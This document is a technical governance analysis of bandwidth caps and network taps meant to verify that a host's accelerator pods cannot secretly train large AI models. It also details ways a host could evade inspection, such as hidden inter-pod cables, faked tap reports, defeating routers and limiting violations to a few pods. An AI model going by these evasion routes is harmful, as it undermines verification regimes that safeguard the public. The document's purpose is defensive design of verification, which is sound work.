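Taps can fail, and the host could switch one off. Cankaya points out that a host gains little from disabling the inspectors' equipment, because they would notice the missing reports. To go unnoticed, the host would have to make the equipment produce plausible false reports. Inspectors should therefore treat a gap in the record as an alarm and test the affected pod as soon as they can.

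Constant monitoring will produce false alarms. If each pod raised one every ten years, 1,000 pods would raise about two a week. Cankaya wants the parties to study the typical causes in advance and agree on steps for investigating an alarm. The host would disclose more at each step until the parties could attribute the alarm to a technical fault or to cheating. The first step could be an active bandwidth test of the same uplink. If the limiter lets through 100 times the cap, the alarm was real and the inspector can look for the reason. If it holds the traffic to the cap, either the monitor was wrong or someone has since restored the limit, and the inspector has to compare the tap's record with the limiter's log and the camera footage.

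### A path that both miss

A hidden cable between two pods bypasses the tap as well as the limiter. If inspectors take both the list of ports to test and the list of fibres to tap from the host's map, both methods will miss any cable the map omits, and a year of clean results is not evidence that the map is complete.

Traffic on the server's internal bus, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin's program also counted, might indirectly reveal data going to an undeclared network card, since that data usually has to cross the bus. But the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart's covert run needs is only 0.04% of the 32 GB/s the bus in their nodes could carry, so it would be lost among ordinary transfers. These readings also come from the host's software.

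Taps on the storage network are more promising. They record which models and datasets the accelerators load and when the accelerators save their progress, so a training run could leave traces there even if its gradients travelled over a hidden cable. The host could avoid some of these traces by saving progress on drives inside the pods, but it would still have to get the finished model out. For a large model, that would take months at 1 Mb/s, and using the fast setting would leave a large outbound transfer in the tap's record.

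If the hidden network also reaches an undeclared storage server, the host can route its storage traffic around the taps too, and they would record none of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues likewise assume that their gateway is the only way in and out, and it works only if that is true.

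## What a cluster that passes could still train

Suppose a cluster passes every test, the readings are accurate and there is no hidden path. The value of that result depends on what the host can still train with 1 Mb/s into and out of each pod. Ordinary training is impossible at that speed, but the host could use training methods that send much less data between pods, or none at all.

### Training with rare exchanges

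The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Most later methods follow the same pattern:

1. Every pod starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each pod trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of local steps and sends nothing to the other pods.
3. Each pod subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. This gives one number per parameter, which sums up all its local steps.
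4. The pod compresses these numbers, for example by dropping the small ones and rounding the rest. Some methods also record what they left out and add it to the next update.
5. The pods exchange the compressed updates, average them and apply the average to the common starting point, so that all the copies match again.

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate that a covert run needs 13.1 MB/s per pod assumes 100 times fewer exchanges and 100 times less data in each. The two factors come from different experiments. A model with 150 million parameters trained about as well as usual with 500 local steps between exchanges, and one with 1.1 billion did slightly worse with 125. A separate method compressed gradients by a factor of 117, but only while fine-tuning an existing model.

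At 1 Mb/s, an 8.12 GB update takes 18 hours to leave the pod. The pod finishes its 100 local steps in about ten minutes and then waits for the transfer, so the run takes about 105 times as long as it would without a cap.

The host could let the pod keep training during those 18 hours, long enough for about 10,000 local steps. However, the copies drift apart as they train, and averaging them works less well the further they have drifted. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), going from 128 to 512 local steps made DiLoCo's perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, 3% worse with two machines and 8% worse with four. The same problem limits use of the fast setting for loading models. If that setting opens once every 48 hours, the pods would have to take about 28,000 local steps between exchanges.

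### What the newest methods need

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that up to 20 groups of accelerators trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each group had at least eight NVIDIA B200s and took 30 local steps, lasting 20 minutes, between exchanges. By its developers' account, this was the largest test of low-communication training at the time.

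Their compression divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 largest in each. Each number kept needs 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The whole update is about 2 GB.

The finished model scored 67.1% on a set of exam questions, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model trained on almost twice as much text. It scored 80.6% on a test of everyday common sense, against 84.3% for Llama 2 70B. The two models were trained on different data, so these scores cannot show how much the method itself reduces quality.

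The run's reported speeds are hard to reconcile. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, with each node limited to 500 Mb/s in and 110 Mb/s out. But downloading 19 updates of 2 GB at 500 Mb/s takes ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limit applied to each of the eight accelerators rather than to the whole node. The amount of data per round is therefore a safer basis for estimates than the link speed.

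Google's newest version of DiLoCo sends more data. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) send a different twenty-fourth of the model at each step, covering all of it every 24 steps. Models with up to 9 billion parameters trained this way did about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Rounding the updates to 4 bits raised the error by 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of accelerators in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as on a single site, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower.

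The 2025 method for decoupling momentum sent 14 times less data than DiLoCo with two machines and 128 local steps. Its perplexity was 4% worse than that of ordinary training.

The table applies each method to Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, with pods of 128 accelerators and 6.2 seconds per step. Compression factors are relative to 16 bits per number, so the factor of 146 that Lidin and colleagues measured against 32 bits becomes 73.

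| Method | Local steps | Compression | Rate each pod needs | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s | Slowdown at 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | None | 131 GB/s | 1,050,000 | 1,050 |
| Douillard and colleagues | 24 | 4 | 1.4 GB/s | 11,000 | 11 |
| Decoupled momentum | 128 | 14 | 73 MB/s | 580 | None |
| Lidin and colleagues | 30 | 73 | 60 MB/s | 480 | None |
| Scher and Thiergart's 2024 assumption | 100 | 100 | 13.1 MB/s | 105 | None |

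None of the newer results achieves as large a reduction as Scher and Thiergart assumed. The best of them would need more than four times as much bandwidth as the covert run they modeled, so a 1 Mb/s cap would be more effective than they calculated. The looser 1 Gb/s cap that Lucid Computing recommends would not slow the last three methods if a full copy of the model fits in each pod.

The table also assumes, as Scher and Thiergart do, that a server outside the pods averages the updates and returns one update of the same size. In the run by Lidin and colleagues, every group downloaded all the others' updates. With 122 pods, each would have to receive 121 times as much data as it sent. A server could merge the updates first, but pods keep different parts of their updates, so the merged update could have values in up to 85% of positions and would need compressing again. Lidin and colleagues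 did not test this. A limiter that lets data into the pod quickly, so that models can load, would remove the download problem for the host, but the pod would still have to send its own updates at the capped rate.

The data rate a pod needs also depends on how fast it computes. The groups of eight accelerators took 40 seconds per step and had to send only 1.6 MB/s, so a 1 Mb/s cap on outgoing data would have slowed them just 13-fold. An agreement that applied the same cap to very small pods would be much weaker, so the cap should depend on the number of accelerators in the pod.

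### How exact the test has to be

If a pod can exchange data while it computes, the slowdown is approximately

slowdown = needed rate / available rate

and never less than 1. The needed rate is the size of an update divided by the time the local steps take. The available rate is the total over every path out of the pod, including any the inspector does not know about.

The table shows how much a host would gain from different mistakes by the inspector, assuming Scher and Thiergart's needed rate of 13.1 MB/s and a run that would take 90 days without a cap.

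| What the inspector missed | Rate available to each pod | Slowdown | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 Mb/s | 105 | 26 years |
| Limiters set to twice the cap | 2 Mb/s | 52 | 13 years |
| Limiters set to ten times the cap | 10 Mb/s | 10 | 2.6 years |
| A 100 Mb/s hidden path at every pod | 101 Mb/s | 1.04 | 93 days |

Misreading the cap by a factor of two hardly matters, because the run would still take over a decade. But if the inspector misses a 100 Mb/s (12.5 MB/s) path at each pod, the run regains almost all of its speed, however accurately the limiters were measured. An inspector with limited time should therefore check more ports and pods before refining each reading.

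The test still needs some precision. The highest acceptable reading is the needed rate divided by the smallest slowdown the parties will accept, which comes to 2.1 Mb/s for a slowdown of 50. The quick test with a pass mark of 10 Mb/s guarantees a slowdown of only about ten, so it cannot rule out a run of two or three years on its own.

A host can benefit from hidden paths at only some of its pods. If ten pods out of 122 have one, they can train together at almost full speed without the others. The run takes about three years, roughly as long as it would if all 122 limiters were set to 8 Mb/s. Random sampling can easily miss such a small group. If ten pods in a cluster of 1,000 are in violation, a sample of 57 includes at least one of them only about 45% of the time.

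Better training methods would leave less room for error. If a future method needed only 1.3 MB/s per pod, the 1 Mb/s cap would slow it about tenfold, or about fivefold if the limiters were set to twice the cap. A hidden 10 Mb/s path would then be nearly as useful as a hidden 100 Mb/s path is under the 2024 estimate.

### Splitting a model's layers between pods

Low-communication training normally needs a full copy of the model in every pod. Training takes more memory than serving because the pod must also store gradients and running averages. Lucid Computing estimates that training needs 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, so a rack with 13.5 TB of fast memory could train a model of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters. A model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size that Lucid's pods are meant to serve, would need at least 36 racks for a single copy.

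The host would then have to put different layers in different pods. In Scher and Thiergart's example of this setup, the 1 Mb/s cap lets 12.5 tokens a second pass from pod to pod. Their conclusion that such a run would be 2,000 times slower than Meta's, even with 100-fold compression, overstates the effect of the cap, because the model in the example is 128 times as deep as Llama and would run much more slowly than Meta's model even without a cap.

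One of Meta's pods processed about 21,000 tokens a second, which is a fairer baseline. The estimate also leaves out the gradients that flow back along the chain, which take up half of each pod's incoming bandwidth. With both corrections, the cap slows the run about 3,400-fold without compression and 34-fold with 100-fold compression. But nobody has shown 100-fold compression of activations in a large training run. Lucid's main estimate assumes the host can achieve only fourfold compression, which makes the slowdown about 850-fold.

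At 1 Gb/s, the same chain would run only about three times slower than normal, even without compression. Lucid's example is much better for the inspector, with a slowdown of about 90 times, mainly because its pods are faster and the activations are wider. But fourfold compression cuts that to about 25 times. Lucid therefore adds a router that sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod. A pod holding one set of layers then can't address the pod holding the next set, so most of what it sends goes to the wrong place. With the router, Lucid calculates slowdowns of about 1,500 times without compression and 370 times with it.

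The host could defeat the router by placing at least 100 pods with the same layers behind it, so that any pod the router picked would be the right one. Lucid proposes that the inspectors assign pods to routers at random and change the assignment regularly. A bandwidth test cannot check any of this, so the inspector would have to send marked requests through the router and see where they arrived.

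### Training inside one pod

A model that fits in one pod can train there without using the inter-pod links, apart from a small flow of training text. Lucid estimates that a rack of 72 current accelerators sustains 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming it reaches 40% of its peak speed. Over a year, that is 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A common rule of thumb for comparing this with known models is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses.

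| Training run | Operations | Time on one rack |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 19 days |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 34 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Lucid's example of a frontier run | 10²⁷ | 110 years |

One rack could thus repeat the largest test of internet training in under three weeks. It could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the end of 2024, in about four months. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take too long to be attractive, and a current frontier run is out of reach.

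Some proposed agreements would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A single rack would reach that total in 40 days, even with every limiter holding to the cap. To enforce such a threshold, inspectors need other evidence, such as records of what the accelerators computed. The cap is better suited to an agreement meant only to prevent models larger than today's.

Larger pods make this worse. If the 9,000 accelerators in one of Google's big pods were as fast as those in Lucid's rack, that pod could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about eleven months. An agreement therefore has to limit pod size as well as link speed.

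A host with 1,000 pods could also run 1,000 small training experiments at once. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that much of the computing at AI companies goes into experiments and that their trial did not cover such work. The cap would not stop a host from developing better training methods on a capped cluster and then using those methods for one large run after leaving the agreement.

### Reinforcement learning and small updates

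In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts often takes most of the computation, and it looks the same as serving users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore warn that the cap may not prevent reinforcement learning, and leave a full analysis to later work.

The traffic is small enough to fit under even the tight cap. At Scher and Thiergart's serving rates, a pod generates about 17 KB of text a second, so one training pod could receive the output of seven others at 125 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart think the text could be compressed to less than one bit per token, a reduction of at least 17 times, which would let more than 100 pods supply the training pod.

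Sending the improved model back is harder, because the full weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to leave the training pod at 1 Mb/s. On the fast setting, the transfer out of the training pod would stand out in a tap's records, although the other pods would appear to be loading a new model as usual.

The host could make this transfer much smaller by training far fewer parameters. A common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters. If these amount to 0.1% of the model, or 405 million parameters, an update is about 0.8 GB and takes 1.8 hours at 1 Mb/s, so the pods could get a new version of the model every few hours without exceeding the cap. Under a 1 Gb/s cap, even the full weights would take less than two hours.

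LoRA would also help pods that train together. Exchanging gradients for 0.1% of the parameters at every step needs 131 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart's reductions for local steps and compression would cut this to 13 KB/s, a tenth of the cap. Nobody has shown that all these savings work together, and developers normally use LoRA to adapt a finished model, not to train one from scratch. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend investigating whether LoRA could replace ordinary training.

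These methods start from an already trained model, so a cap that prevents the training of large new models still limits what the host can achieve. But if the host already has a strong model when the agreement begins, the cap does little to stop the host from improving it.

### Whether the gap will last

Scher and Thiergart think better training methods are unlikely to close the gap between training and serving traffic, although they expect the cap to need adjusting over time. Text compression would help the inspector, because if the cap had to allow only one bit per token instead of 17, the parties could lower the cap considerably without slowing the host's service.

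Their confidence is limited because developers could come to spend most of their computation generating high-quality training data and only a small share updating the model. A cap would not slow the data generation, so it would slow such a run much less.

Lucid Computing calls its design a short-to-medium-term deterrent that new techniques could weaken. One would be strong compression of activations that works for large models. Another would combine many models, each small enough for one pod, into one that matches a single large model. Lucid Computing says no published method of this second kind yet does as well as ordinary frontier training.

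*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, treats the trend as a bigger threat. It argues that falling communication needs could let large companies split a training run across distant clusters and let volunteers train models over the internet. Pods behind a cap are in much the same position as distant clusters, but the links these methods have used so far are hundreds of times faster than the tight caps allow.

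Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralised training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. That limit is reassuring about volunteers, but much less so about a host under inspection, which already has the accelerators and lacks only the bandwidth between them.
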